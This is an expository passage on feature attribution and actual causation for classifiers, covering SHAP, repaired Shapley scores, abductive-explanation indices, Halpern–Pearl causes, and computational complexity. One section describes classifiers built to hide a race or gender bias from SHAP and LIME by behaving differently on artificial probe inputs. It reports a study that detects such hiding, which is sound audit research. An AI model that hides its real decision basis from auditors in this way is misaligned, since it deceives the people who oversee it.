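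SHAP can give credit to an irrelevant feature and none to the feature that determines the output. Consider a model that returns 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, it returns −1/2 if x2 is 0 and 3/2 if x2 is 1. At (1,1), x1 determines the output and x2 is irrelevant, yet the SHAP scores are 0 for x1 and 1/4 for x2. This happens because the scores are computed from expected outputs, which depend on the model's values where x1 is 0. Different values there could produce almost any score.

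Létoffé and colleagues want a score to be 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. They also want it to stay the same when the outputs are relabelled, and to make sense for non-numeric classes.

Their milder repair sets a coalition's value to the probability that the model's output matches the instance's output when only the coalition's features are fixed. They tested it on six small decision trees with more than two classes, over 112 instances. The standard SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified tool never did. But when a binary classifier returns 1 for the instance, the probability of the same output equals the expected output, so the scores are the ordinary SHAP scores and an irrelevant feature can still outrank a relevant one.

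The full repair gives a coalition the value 1 if its features' values guarantee the output, and 0 otherwise. A feature gets credit only in the orders where adding it to the features before it first guarantees the output. An irrelevant feature never does this, so it scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that every relevant feature scores more than 0. For the refused loan applicant, the scores become 1/2 for being an employee, 1/2 for the salary and 0 for the savings. In the four-feature classifier, x1 gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each.

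They also prove that the scores are the same if a coalition is worth 1 when changing its members can alter the output. This is because a coalition can alter the output exactly when the features outside it do not guarantee that output. A feature that completes a guarantee in one order completes a successful change in the reverse order, so averaging over all orders gives the same scores. The repaired score, developed by critics of SHAP, is thus the Shapley share that Baier and colleagues' method, developed from theories of actual causation, gives when the agents are features.

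It shares that measure's drawbacks. The scores always add up to 1, so they do not distinguish AND from OR at (1,1). They are never negative, so they cannot show that the savings counted in the applicant's favour. Like the degree of responsibility, it ignores how common each value is.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, built a tool that estimates the repaired scores by sampling random orders. Checking every possible input would take too long, so the tool treats a coalition as guaranteeing the output if no sampled input with a different output shares its values. They compared the tool's rankings with SHAP's on 50 test instances from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 images of handwritten digits. To make the comparison fair, they had both tools use the inputs that SHAP had sampled. They looked mainly at the top five features and found essentially no correlation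 between the rankings.

They take this as further evidence against SHAP, but disagreement alone does not show which ranking is better. A sample can also make guarantees look easier to obtain than they are. In a dataset with 180 features, fixing a few of an instance's values may rule out every sampled input with a different output, even if many unsampled inputs would break the guarantee.

### Three scores built from guarantees

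A person could also be shown the abductive explanations themselves. One difficulty is that there may be many of them. In 2024, Biradar, Izza and colleagues, in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, considered a model that approves a loan if the applicant meets any one of three conditions:

- being over 20 and wanting the loan for education
- having a credit score above 700
- having more than 50,000 in the bank

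An applicant who meets all three has three abductive explanations: age together with purpose, credit score, and bank balance. Someone who saw only the first could not tell whether the credit score had mattered. Biradar and colleagues therefore combine all the abductive explanations into one score per feature. Let Mᵢ be the set of abductive explanations that contain feature i, and |S| the number of features in an explanation S. Their three scores are:

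- Responsibility index: 1/|S| for the smallest S in Mᵢ, or 0 if Mᵢ is empty.
- Deegan–Packel index: Σ 1/|S| over every S in Mᵢ.
- Holler–Packel index: |Mᵢ|, the number of explanations that contain the feature.

The Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel indices come from the study of voting power. For this applicant, the responsibility and Deegan–Packel indices both give age and purpose 1/2 each, and credit score and bank balance 1 each. The Holler–Packel index gives all four features 1 because each belongs to one explanation. All three indices give irrelevant features 0.

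Biradar and colleagues prove that each of the three indices is the only one that satisfies its own set of axioms. All three sets require that irrelevant features score 0 and that the order of the features doesn't affect the scores. The Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel axioms also require that a feature's score not fall when it gains explanations and loses none, and that it stay the same if its explanations do. These two sets differ only in what the scores must add up to. For Deegan–Packel the total is the number of explanations, and for Holler–Packel it is the sum of the number of features in each explanation.

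That makes the uniqueness results less impressive, because choosing the total is in effect choosing the index. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, an earlier paper by Biradar and two of the same colleagues, concedes that the total required for a version of the Holler–Packel index "is not intuitively obvious".

Scores on the responsibility index need not add up to a fixed total. Under its axioms, a feature's score depends only on the size of its smallest explanation, and smaller explanations give higher scores. A feature whose only explanation contains just that feature must score 1. Under another axiom, a feature made by merging several relevant features, as when a bank replaces three address fields with one, may not score more than the original features' total. It must score exactly that total if the original features together were the smallest explanation for each of them.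 For example, merging age and purpose turns two scores of 1/2 into one score of 1.

Biradar and colleagues also prove that no score can satisfy the axioms shared by the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices and always add up to 1. With the OR classifier, for example, if {x1} is the only explanation of an output, x1 must get the full 1. Adding {x2} as a second explanation leaves x1's own explanations unchanged, so x1 must still get 1. By symmetry x2 also gets 1, and the total is 2. The repair by Létoffé and colleagues keeps the total at 1 by reducing x1's score to 1/2 when x2 becomes an alternative. Whether that is right depends on whether a value that was enough by itself should lose credit because another was also enough.

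### A test with deceptive classifiers

To see whether their scores are useful in practice, Biradar and colleagues tried them on classifiers built with other researchers' method for hiding a bias. Such a classifier bases its output only on a sensitive feature, such as race, when the input looks like real data, and on harmless features otherwise. SHAP runs the model on many artificial combinations of values, so the harmless features can dominate its scores.

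One classifier used data on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and the other used data on 1,000 loan applicants. The sensitive feature was race in the first and gender in the second. The table shows how often each feature ranked first in the test data, with ties allowed. The defendants' classifier had two harmless features with similar results, and the table includes only one.

| Feature | SHAP | Responsibility index | Holler–Packel | Deegan–Packel |
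| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race (defendants) | 41.6% | 94.6% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Harmless feature (defendants) | 25.2% | 60.8% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Gender (loans) | 0% | 93% | 87% | 87% |
| Harmless feature (loans) | 96% | 55% | 17% | 17% |

All three indices detected the bias far more often than SHAP did. They also did better than LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simpler model, on classifiers designed to deceive LIME. According to Biradar and colleagues, the remaining failures occurred on inputs that the classifier had misclassified as artificial, for which it did use the harmless features.

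The responsibility index put the sensitive feature first most often, but it also put a harmless feature first in more than half of the cases. Many of these must have been ties. The other two indices separated the features better because they use more than the smallest explanation. The experiment is good evidence that scores based on guarantees are harder to fool, but weaker evidence about relevance in general, since the researchers built the classifiers to defeat tools like SHAP.

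### An index that reverses responsibility

Despite its name, the responsibility index differs from Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility because it uses the smallest set of values that guarantees the output, rather than the smallest set of changes that alters it. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* had earlier applied the same formula to minimal sets of changes, where it matches Chockler and Halpern's measure. Using sets that guarantee the output instead can reverse the results.

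| Classifier and instance | Degree of responsibility | Responsibility index | Deegan–Packel | Repaired Shapley score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 AND x2 at (1,1) | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x1 OR x2 at (1,1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1,1,1) | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Bank's classifier at (1,1,1) | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

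A value's responsibility index is 1 if the value was enough for the output by itself, while its degree of responsibility is 1 if the output would have been different without it. In the forest fire example, each match has an index of 1 if either match alone was enough and 1/2 if both were needed. A lawyer using the but-for test would score the matches higher when both were needed.

In the third row, the responsibility index avoids the three-way tie that critics of the degree of responsibility objected to. In the last row, the degree of responsibility does better. The successful applicant's salary belongs to both abductive explanations, and a low salary alone would have led to a refusal. The degree of responsibility singles out the salary, but the index gives it the same 1/2 as the applicant's employment and savings.

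## Does it matter how the model reached its output?

All the scores so far depend only on the classifier's output for each input, and Bertossi counts this as a strength of the responsibility score. But two classifiers can give the same output for every input and still work differently, and the difference can affect what caused an output.

Urbaniak and colleagues illustrate this with the Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks an applicant's credit only if the applicant is a man and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. Intuitively, it does so because she is a woman, since it never checked her credit. Bob also has bad credit, and the bank checks it and rejects him because of it.

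Judged only by its inputs and outputs, the bank's rule is "male AND good credit". Alice meets neither condition, and failing either one was enough for a refusal, so her case matches the OR classifier at (1,1). If the background distribution treats each feature as an independent fair coin flip, gender and credit tie, each with a SHAP score of 1/8 towards the refusal and a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Both measures do better on Bob's case, where they rank his credit well above his gender.

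### Opening up the bank

The missing fact is that Alice never failed a credit check. To represent it, the causal model needs an intermediate variable:

- check failed = male AND bad credit
- loan = male AND NOT check failed

These equations give every applicant the same output as before. They also have the same form as the story of Suzy and Billy. Being a woman corresponds to Suzy's throw, bad credit to Billy's throw, and a failed check to Billy's rock hitting the bottle.

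Changing only Alice's gender does not get her the loan, because the bank would then check her credit and she would fail. But Halpern's modified definition lets us hold other variables at their actual values. Alice did not fail a check, and a man who has not failed one gets the loan. Her gender is therefore a cause of the refusal, with "check failed" as the witness set. Her credit is not a cause with any witness set, because this bank never lends to a woman. Gender and credit together are not a cause either, because a cause must be minimal and gender meets the second condition by itself.

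Under Halpern's way of counting, gender's degree of responsibility stays at 1/2, but credit's falls from 1/2 to 0. Chockler and Halpern's original formula would raise gender's degree to 1, the same as for Suzy's throw.

Actual causation distinguishes a preempted feature from the one that caused the output only if the causal model includes the steps the classifier takes from input to output. Most tools for black-box classifiers leave those steps out.

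Some features are causes however the model reached its output. Bob's bad credit, for example, was a but-for cause, and a but-for cause remains a cause whatever intermediate variables we add, because its witness set can be empty.

### Who chooses the intermediate variables?

The verdict on Alice depends on a detail of the loan equation, which implies that an unchecked man would get the loan, although the bank's rule never leaves a man unchecked. Suppose instead that we record the result of the check as "none", "passed" or "failed", and grant the loan only if the result is "passed". Every applicant still gets the same output. Alice's result is "none", and if we hold it there, a man is refused too. Changing her gender alone no longer gets her the loan with any witness set, so the cause is again gender and credit together.

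| Description of the bank | Cause of Alice's refusal |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs and output only | Gender and credit together |
| A man gets the loan unless he fails a check | Gender |
| An applicant gets the loan only by passing a check | Gender and credit together |
| The bank looks at gender only if credit is good | Credit |

A bank that looks at credit first works differently, so it should get a different verdict. But "unless he fails a check" and "only by passing a check" describe the same bank. One can argue for the first description because it lists the bank's reasons for refusing someone, and Alice wants a refusal explained. Still, how the bank treats actual applicants doesn't support one description over the other.

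Adding variables can also turn an irrelevant feature into a cause. Suppose another bank sends men to one desk and women to a second desk, and both desks lend to anyone with good credit. Gender makes no difference to any decision. When the men's desk approves a man's loan, the women's desk does not approve it, because it never received the application. If we hold that fact fixed while changing his gender, neither desk approves the loan, so under the modified definition, being a man was a cause of his approval. His gender did determine which desk handled the application, but telling him that he got the loan because he is a man would be misleading.

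### Routes inside a neural network

Researchers can inspect a neural network's whole computation, but they still have to choose which variables to describe it with. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, treats a network as a complete causal graph from inputs to outputs. The nodes of that graph can be single neurons, attention heads (components that move information between words) or whole layers, and Mueller urges researchers to say which they are using.

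The choice of outcome also matters. Researchers studying how a small language model continues a numbered list found a component that promotes the next number, but nothing in their graph led into it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that component's activity as the outcome. In the new graph, features that detect individual numbers fed into features that detect lists of numbers, and then into features that detect increasing sequences.

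Researchers usually test a component by ablating it (switching it off or replacing its activity) and checking whether the output changes. This is a but-for test, and it has the same weaknesses inside a network as it has for matches and rocks. If two neurons can each push a third to its maximum, ablating either one changes almost nothing. Mueller concedes that researchers had not yet shown this kind of overdetermination in large language models. In these models, several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference.

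There is better evidence for preemption. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a well-known case in the language model GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary". Three attention heads help to write the name. Ablating all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Mueller expects simple ablation to find the primary component in such cases and miss only the backup, but here it would come close to missing the primary heads too.

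The modified Halpern–Pearl definition suggests a better test, which is to ablate the three heads while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. Gong and colleagues did essentially this with the backups their own method had found, and the preference for "Mary" fell sharply. They wanted to confirm that the backups carry out the repair, and the experiment is also a witness test for the three primary heads.

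Finding the backups is harder. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component in any measurement of single components in the intact model. Their method ranks components by how much the effect of ablating each one grows after the primary heads are removed. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.941 at picking out the documented backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, their method scored about 0.40.

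A dormant backup is not an actual cause of the output, just as Billy's throw was not an actual cause of the bottle breaking. Mueller describes backups as redundant causes that researchers miss, but for a single output it would be more accurate to say that researchers miss what the model would have done if the active mechanism had failed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such components are dormant. In each of four language models, they found one or two neurons that carry more than half of the model's judgement about whether a statement is true. They weakened and then reversed the signal from these neurons in steps, and measured how other components responded. Of 81 components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on when needed would do nothing at first and then start to contribute. Of those 68, 52 opposed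 the neurons' signal even in the intact model. Ablating the neurons removes the signal these components were opposing, which looks like repair. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the "Mary" task showed the same opposition.

If that is right, preemption is the wrong description, because these components were affecting the output all along, while Billy's rock contributed nothing to the actual outcome. The evidence from the four larger models covers only components whose weights relate to words for truth and falsity, and the proportional pattern holds only within the normal range of activity. The witness test works on either account because it needs only the components' actual values.

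The problem of the two desks is also more pressing in networks, because they contain thousands of components that could serve as witnesses. If a feature counts as a cause whenever some set of these components reveals a dependence, many features that made no difference to the output may qualify.

### Averaging over witnesses

Urbaniak and colleagues propose a score, probabilistic causal impact, that measures how often randomly chosen witness sets reveal a dependence, rather than whether some witness set does. In their example, someone drops a lit match far from a petrol station, the match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, and the squirrel runs to the station and burns it down. Some witness set makes dropping the match a cause of the fire, just as if the person had dropped it beside a pump. A score that gives little weight to such a fluke can assign less responsibility in the squirrel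 case.

The person using the score lists suspects, which are the possible causes, and possible witnesses. The score for one suspect then comes from repeating these steps many times:

1. Draw the chance factors in the model, such as whether the bank happens to check this applicant.
2. Draw a set of suspects that includes the one in question, and a set of witnesses to hold at their actual values.
3. Draw alternative values for the chosen suspects.
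4. Run the model with the suspects at their actual values. This is the sufficiency world, and it should reproduce the actual outcome.
5. Run the model again with the suspects at their alternative values. This is the necessity world, and the outcome should change.
6. Score the pair of runs. For a yes-or-no outcome, the pair scores 1 if both worlds came out as they should, and 0 otherwise.

The final score is the average, multiplied by the probability that a randomly drawn set of suspects includes this one.

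To apply the score to Alice's case, Urbaniak and colleagues make the bank's decisions less predictable. The bank now checks 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, and rejects anyone it does not check. Men who fail the check still get a loan 5 per cent of the time, and women who pass are refused 10 per cent of the time. In the population, gender and credit are each set by a fair coin flip. The suspects are gender and credit, and the only possible witness is "check failed".

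The three possible sets of suspects and two choices of witness set (none, or "check failed") give six combinations, each with a weight of 1/6. Four of them include gender. The table shows the chance that Alice gets a loan in the necessity world, depending on when the bank would have checked her.

| What changes | Witness | Checked as a woman or a man (20%) | Checked only as a man (70%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
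| Gender | None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gender | Check failed | 0.05 | 1 |
| Gender and credit | None | 1 | 1 |
| Gender and credit | Check failed | 0.05 | 1 |

In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, the bank would not have checked Alice either way, so she never gets a loan. Adding up each column and dividing by 6 gives 0.192 and 0.508, and weighting these by 20 and 70 per cent gives 0.394. In the sufficiency world the bank always refuses her. In their worked example, Urbaniak and colleagues count this side as 2/3, the share of suspect sets that include gender, and multiply it by 0.394 to get 0.263 for gender. The same calculation for credit gives 0.298 × 2/3, or 0.199. Their general definition uses the same draw for both worlds, which would remove the factor of 2/3, but gender ranks above credit either way.

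### What the choice of witnesses decides

The next table compares these results with SHAP. Urbaniak and colleagues report the first three rows, and the same method gives the other two.

| Score for Alice's refusal | Gender | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.107 | 0.174 |
| Causal impact, no witnesses | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| Causal impact, witness "check failed" | 0.263 | 0.199 |
| Causal impact, witness "checked" | 0.128 | 0.162 |
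| Causal impact, both witnesses available | 0.144 | 0.121 |

SHAP ranks Alice's bad credit above her gender because about 2 per cent of applicants with bad credit get a loan, compared with 9 per cent of women. This ranking is a reasonable explanation of why her chances were below average, but not of why the bank refused her.

Without witnesses, the new score ranks credit first, as SHAP does, so its advantage depends on the witness. Gender comes first when the witness is "check failed", but credit comes first again when it is "checked", which records whether the bank looked at her credit. This bank rejects men it has not checked, so changing her gender does not help when "checked" is held at "no". The simpler bank showed the same sensitivity to the choice of witness, and averaging has not removed it.

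The score does change sensibly with better information. The figures in the table allow for the possibility that the bank checked Alice. If her file shows that it did not, the scores with "check failed" as the witness become 0.297 for gender and 0.194 for credit. If the file shows that she failed a check, they become 0.128 for gender and 0.217 for credit, which rightly puts credit first.

A preempted feature still gets a considerable share. Urbaniak and colleagues defend this by arguing that the bank checks some women's credit, so credit might have been the reason for its decision. But in the original example, the bank checks no women's credit, and the method still gives Alice's credit two thirds of the score it gives her gender. All of that score comes from draws that change credit and gender together.

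An irrelevant feature can gain a score in the same way. If we add Alice's shoe size as a third suspect in the original bank and give every set of suspects equal weight, it scores half as much as her gender. If we drew only one suspect at a time, her credit and her shoe size would both score 0, but so would each match in the forest fire. Urbaniak and colleagues show how to recover the actual causes exactly, by keeping only the sets that score above 0 and contain no smaller set that does. The result is again a yes-or-no verdict, which their score was meant to replace.

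The number of possible witnesses also affects the score. In a story that Pearl uses, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another empties the canteen. If tests show that the poison killed the traveller, the poisoner's score is 1/3. Urbaniak and colleagues then make the dose fatal only one time in ten, and the score falls to 5/24, which they welcome because the poison has become less reliable. But the tests have already shown that this dose was fatal, so the one-in-ten chance never enters the calculation, and a dose certain to kill would also score 5/24 in the new model. Their breakdown shows that the score falls because the new model adds "the poison was fatal" to the possible witnesses, which reduces the weight of the one witness set that fully reveals the poisoner's role.

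### Larger models

Urbaniak and colleagues also tested the score on a synthetic model that combines overdetermination, preemption, causes that are both necessary and sufficient, and an irrelevant variable. The differences between scores agreed with the results of an actual causation analysis in all ten of their checks.

A second test used increasingly large versions of the rock-throwing story, with an hour of computing time for each size. An exact search over sets of causes and witnesses ran out of time at about 17 variables. The sampling method, using only the necessity world, reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on its settings. It identified the right causes more than 85 per cent of the time up to about 60 variables. This problem suits sampling because a successful witness set still works when variables are added, so small witness sets are enough. In other models, only a few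 rare witness sets might reveal a dependence, and sampling could miss them or take as long as the exact search.

The score also applies to outcomes that vary by degree. In a simulated epidemic with a lockdown and a mask rule, a but-for test could not separate the two policies' contributions to the size of the peak. The score assigned the lockdown about twice as much responsibility as the mask rule, and ranked it first in 18 of 20 simulated epidemics.

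The largest application was to a house-valuation model in commercial use, with components trained on millions of data points. SHAP gave nearly all the credit to a few variables close to the final estimate, while the new score spread it over variables further back. Nobody knows the right attribution for this model, and a confidentiality agreement keeps the variables' names secret, so readers cannot judge which ranking makes more sense. Urbaniak and colleagues accept that this case shows only that the method is feasible.

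Anyone applying the method has to supply a full causal model that can simulate what would have happened in the individual case. They also have to choose the possible witnesses, the weights on sets of suspects and witnesses, and the alternative values. Urbaniak and colleagues reply that SHAP relies on similar but unstated choices, such as always averaging over coalitions of every size. That is fair, but it also means two careful analysts can reach different rankings for Alice with either method.

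### Putting causal structure inside the average

Other researchers have kept Shapley's averaging but changed how they calculate a coalition's value. Causal SHAP, which Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, draws the absent features from the distribution they would have if someone set the coalition's features to the instance's values. Setting one feature can then affect others that depend on it.

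This does not change Alice's scores of 0.107 and 0.174, because gender and credit do not affect each other. Urbaniak and colleagues therefore also ran causal SHAP with "check failed" as a third feature. Alice's credit still scored highest, at 0.176, followed by her gender at 0.097 and "check failed" at 0.007. Bob's scores were undefined, because calculating them required the output for an applicant with good credit who had failed the check, who cannot exist in the model.

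In another of their examples, a signal X determines M, and M determines Y, with a little noise at each step. When all three variables equal 1, both forms of SHAP give X and M scores of 0.25 each for the value of Y. Probabilistic causal impact, without any witnesses, gives X 0.249 and M 0.283. Urbaniak and colleagues prefer a method that separates direct from indirect causes, although they admit that ranking the direct cause higher is only a convention. The more important difference is that when all three variables are at their averages, every SHAP score is 0 because there is no departure from the average to divide. Y still depends on X and M, and probabilistic causal impact gives them 0.154 and 0.189 respectively.

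Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, go further and build the average from changes to the actual case. They pick a second case at random, give a set of variables the values they have in that case, and let everything else in the actual case respond according to the causal equations. If u stands for the circumstances of the actual case and u′ for those of the random one, the worth of a set Z for an outcome Y is

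worth(Z) = E[ Y(u) − Y(u; Z ← Z(u′)) ]

where Z ← Z(u′) means setting Z to its values in the random case. A variable's counterfactual Shapley value is the amount it adds to this worth, averaged over all orders in which the variables could join the set. An earlier method, by Sharma and colleagues in 2022, compared the actual case with a single fixed reference instead.

Lee and colleagues prove that their scores have three properties. First, a variable scores 0 if it could not have affected the outcome in any situation consistent with the evidence. Second, the scores detect causes whenever any other method with the first property could, except in a set of models with probability zero. Third, of two causes with the same effect, the more unusual one scores higher, so lightning would score higher than oxygen as a cause of a fire.

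On the original bank, with only gender and credit in the model, this method gives each 1/8 of Alice's refusal, as SHAP does. The two methods always agree when the output depends only on independent inputs, because reversing the order of the features turns one calculation into the other. Adding "check failed" changes the attributions to 1/6 for gender and 1/24 each for credit and "check failed", so gender now gets four times as much as credit. But if the model instead records the result of the check and requires a pass, that result gets 1/6, and gender and credit get 1/24 each.

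Shapley averaging can therefore give a higher score to the feature that actually caused the output, provided that the model includes the right part of the route. It is just as sensitive as the Halpern–Pearl definition to the description of that route, and it still gives the preempted feature a small positive score.

Lee and colleagues also stress that data almost never determine a causal model uniquely. In an experiment with coloured images of digits, they could give only ranges for their scores. This ambiguity is a serious obstacle when the intermediate variables stand for events in an applicant's life, but less of one when the question is what a bank's own program did, since the program's code supplies the equations.

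## Which measure is harder to compute?

Even when a program's code supplies every equation, the obvious way to compute either measure is to try every set of features, and 30 features have about a billion sets. A Shapley value is a weighted count over all of these sets, while a degree of responsibility depends only on the size of the smallest set of other features that must be changed to make the output depend on the feature being scored.

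The difference is easiest to see in a monotone classifier, whose output never falls when a feature rises from 0 to 1. Suppose that all n features of the instance are 1, that the output is 1, and that features outside a coalition take the value 0. For feature i, let cₖ be the number of contingency sets of size k. Then

Shapley value = Σ cₖ × k! (n − k − 1)! / n!

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1) for the smallest k with cₖ > 0

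In x1 OR (x2 AND x3), x1 has two contingency sets of size 1 and one of size 2, so its Shapley value is 2/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. The only contingency set for x2 is {x1}, so its Shapley value is 1/6. Both features have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The number of contingency sets of each size is enough to compute both scores, but computing responsibility requires only the size of the smallest set.

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, and computer scientists call such a method fast. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast way to count the solutions to every such problem.

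### Searching for a cause

How hard it is to identify an actual cause depends on the version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Eiter and Lukasiewicz determined the computational complexity for the original version in 2002. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues did so for the updated version in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), and Halpern did so for the modified version.

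| Version | Candidate cause | Variables with any number of values | Yes-or-no variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | One value | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NP-complete |
| Updated | One value | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Updated | A set of values | D₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | One value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Modified | A set of values | D₁ᴾ-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

The original definition needs only one row because its causes are always single values. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but checking one for a Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem can require another search. The updated definition has this difficulty because the outcome must stay the same under every partial version of the proposed adjustment. Problems in the D classes combine a search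 for a set that works with a check that no smaller part of it does.

The modified definition is easier to check because it drops the clause about partial adjustments. Once someone proposes a witness set and a new value for the candidate cause, one run of the model is enough to check them.

Halpern's proof shows why finding the witness set is still hard. It starts with any logical formula over the variables X1 to Xn and builds a model in which another variable, X0, passes its value to all of them. The outcome is 1 if X0 is 1 and the formula is true, and 0 otherwise. In the actual situation, every variable is 0. To test whether X0 is a cause of the outcome, we change it to 1 and choose which of the others to hold at 0, while the rest follow X0 to 1. This choice can produce any assignment of values to X1 to Xn, so X0 is a cause exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

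A classifier with independent inputs doesn't require a search for a witness set, because that set can be empty. Checking whether one yes-or-no feature is a but-for cause takes one extra run of the classifier. A feature that matters only in combination with others still requires a search.

Grading the causes adds little difficulty. With n variables, the degree of responsibility can only be 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/n. A binary search can therefore find it by repeatedly asking whether the degree is at least 1/k, which takes about ten questions for 1,000 variables. Chockler and Halpern proved that, under the original definition, computing the degree is as hard as any calculation that asks this few questions of a Σ₂ᴾ problem. For yes-or-no variables, the questions are only NP problems, as Chockler, Halpern and Orna Kupferman showed in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*

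### SHAP scores reveal a count

Bertossi and colleagues proved that SHAP scores are #P-hard to compute even for a very simple kind of classifier, the monotone 2CNF formula. Such a formula joins clauses with AND, and each clause joins two features with OR. Counting the assignments that make the formula true is #P-hard, even though finding one is trivial, since setting every feature to 1 works.

Suppose the background features are independent fair coin flips. The average output is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. At the instance where every feature is 1, the output is 1, and the SHAP scores add up to the output minus the average. Rearranging gives

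number of satisfying assignments = 2ⁿ × (1 − Σ φᵢ)

A fast method for computing SHAP scores would therefore also count satisfying assignments quickly. For example, (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3), which is equivalent to x2 OR (x1 AND x3), has SHAP scores of 2/24, 5/24 and 2/24 at (1,1,1). These add up to 3/8, so the formula has 8 × (1 − 3/8) = 5 satisfying assignments.

Bertossi describes a generalisation to any instance and any classifier with yes-or-no features and output, in which the actual output replaces the 1 in the formula. The problem remains hard even when the classifier's internals are visible, because the formula in the proof is already fully visible.

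Responsibility is easy to compute for the same formula at the same instance. Changing one feature never alters the output, because the other feature in each clause is still 1. Changing both features in a clause makes that clause false and so changes the output. Every feature that appears in a clause therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, however long the formula is.

But this advantage depends on the instance. If every feature is 0 instead, the output is 0, and changing the output to 1 requires turning on at least one feature in every clause. If we draw each feature as a point and each clause as a line between two points, this means choosing points that touch every line. Finding the smallest such set of points is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. The highest degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of that set, so computing the degrees is also NP-hard. The SHAP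 scores are still #P-hard to compute.

Responsibility can also be hard to compute when every feature is 1. Suppose a bank accepts any one of several packages of documents, and an applicant has submitted all the documents. To reverse the approval, we must remove at least one document from every package. Finding the smallest set of documents to remove is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard when packages overlap. In *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020), Bertossi turned a database query into a classifier with one feature for each stored fact, and proved that for some fast classifiers of this kind, deciding whether a feature's responsibility exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete.

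SHAP is the harder measure in the worst case. Counting a problem's solutions also tells us whether it has any, so #P-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a fast method for counting would give fast methods for every problem in the table above.

### When both are easy

Both measures are easy to compute for decision trees. We find the minimal sets of changes by listing every leaf with a different output, noting which of the instance's values would have to change to reach it, and discarding any set that contains another. The bank that looks at salary for employees and savings for self-employed people has two leaves that refuse a loan. For an employee with savings who gets the loan, these leaves give the same two minimal sets as before, salary alone and employment together with savings.

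SHAP scores can be computed quickly for deterministic and decomposable circuits, a class that includes decision trees. In these circuits, the inputs to an AND gate share no features, and at most one input to an OR gate can be true at a time. If the features are independent, the probability that an AND gate is true is the product of its inputs' probabilities, and for an OR gate it is their sum. For a NOT gate, it is 1 minus the input's probability. Applying these rules in one pass through the circuit gives the average output, and a more detailed version gives the SHAP scores. Bertossi notes that relaxing either condition makes counting #P-hard again.

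This method can also help compute responsibility if we keep a separate count for each number of changed features. The smallest number that yields a different output gives the highest degree of responsibility.

For read-once formulas, in which each feature appears only once, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues compute every feature's degree in time proportional to the formula's length. Suppose a bank grants a loan under this rule:

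(job AND salary) OR (guarantor AND (savings OR property))

An applicant has all five features. The first pass works upwards from the features and counts the fewest changes that would reverse each part of the formula. This count is 1 for a single feature. For a gate, it is the smaller of the two inputs' counts if reversing either input would reverse the gate, and their sum if both inputs have to be reversed.

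The second pass works downwards from the whole formula and counts the other changes needed before each part becomes decisive. The count for the whole formula is 0. If both inputs to a gate have to be reversed to change its output, each input's count is the gate's count plus the number of changes needed to reverse the other input. If reversing either input is enough, both have the same count as the gate.

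| Part of the formula | Cost of reversing it | Other changes needed | Degree of responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole formula | 2 | 0 | |
| job AND salary | 1 | 1 | |
| Job, salary | 1 each | 1 | 1/2 each |
| guarantor AND (savings OR property) | 1 | 1 | |
| Guarantor | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| savings OR property | 2 | 1 | |
| Savings, property | 1 each | 2 | 1/3 each |

Savings have a degree of 1/3 because reversing the decision through them also requires removing the property and either the job or the salary.

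If the salary had been too low, only the guarantor's side of the formula would have supported the loan. The second pass would then follow only that side and give 1 to the guarantor, 1/2 each to savings and property, and 0 to the job and salary. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, the job would still get 1/3, for the same reason that loading an unfired gun counted as a cause of the prisoner's death.

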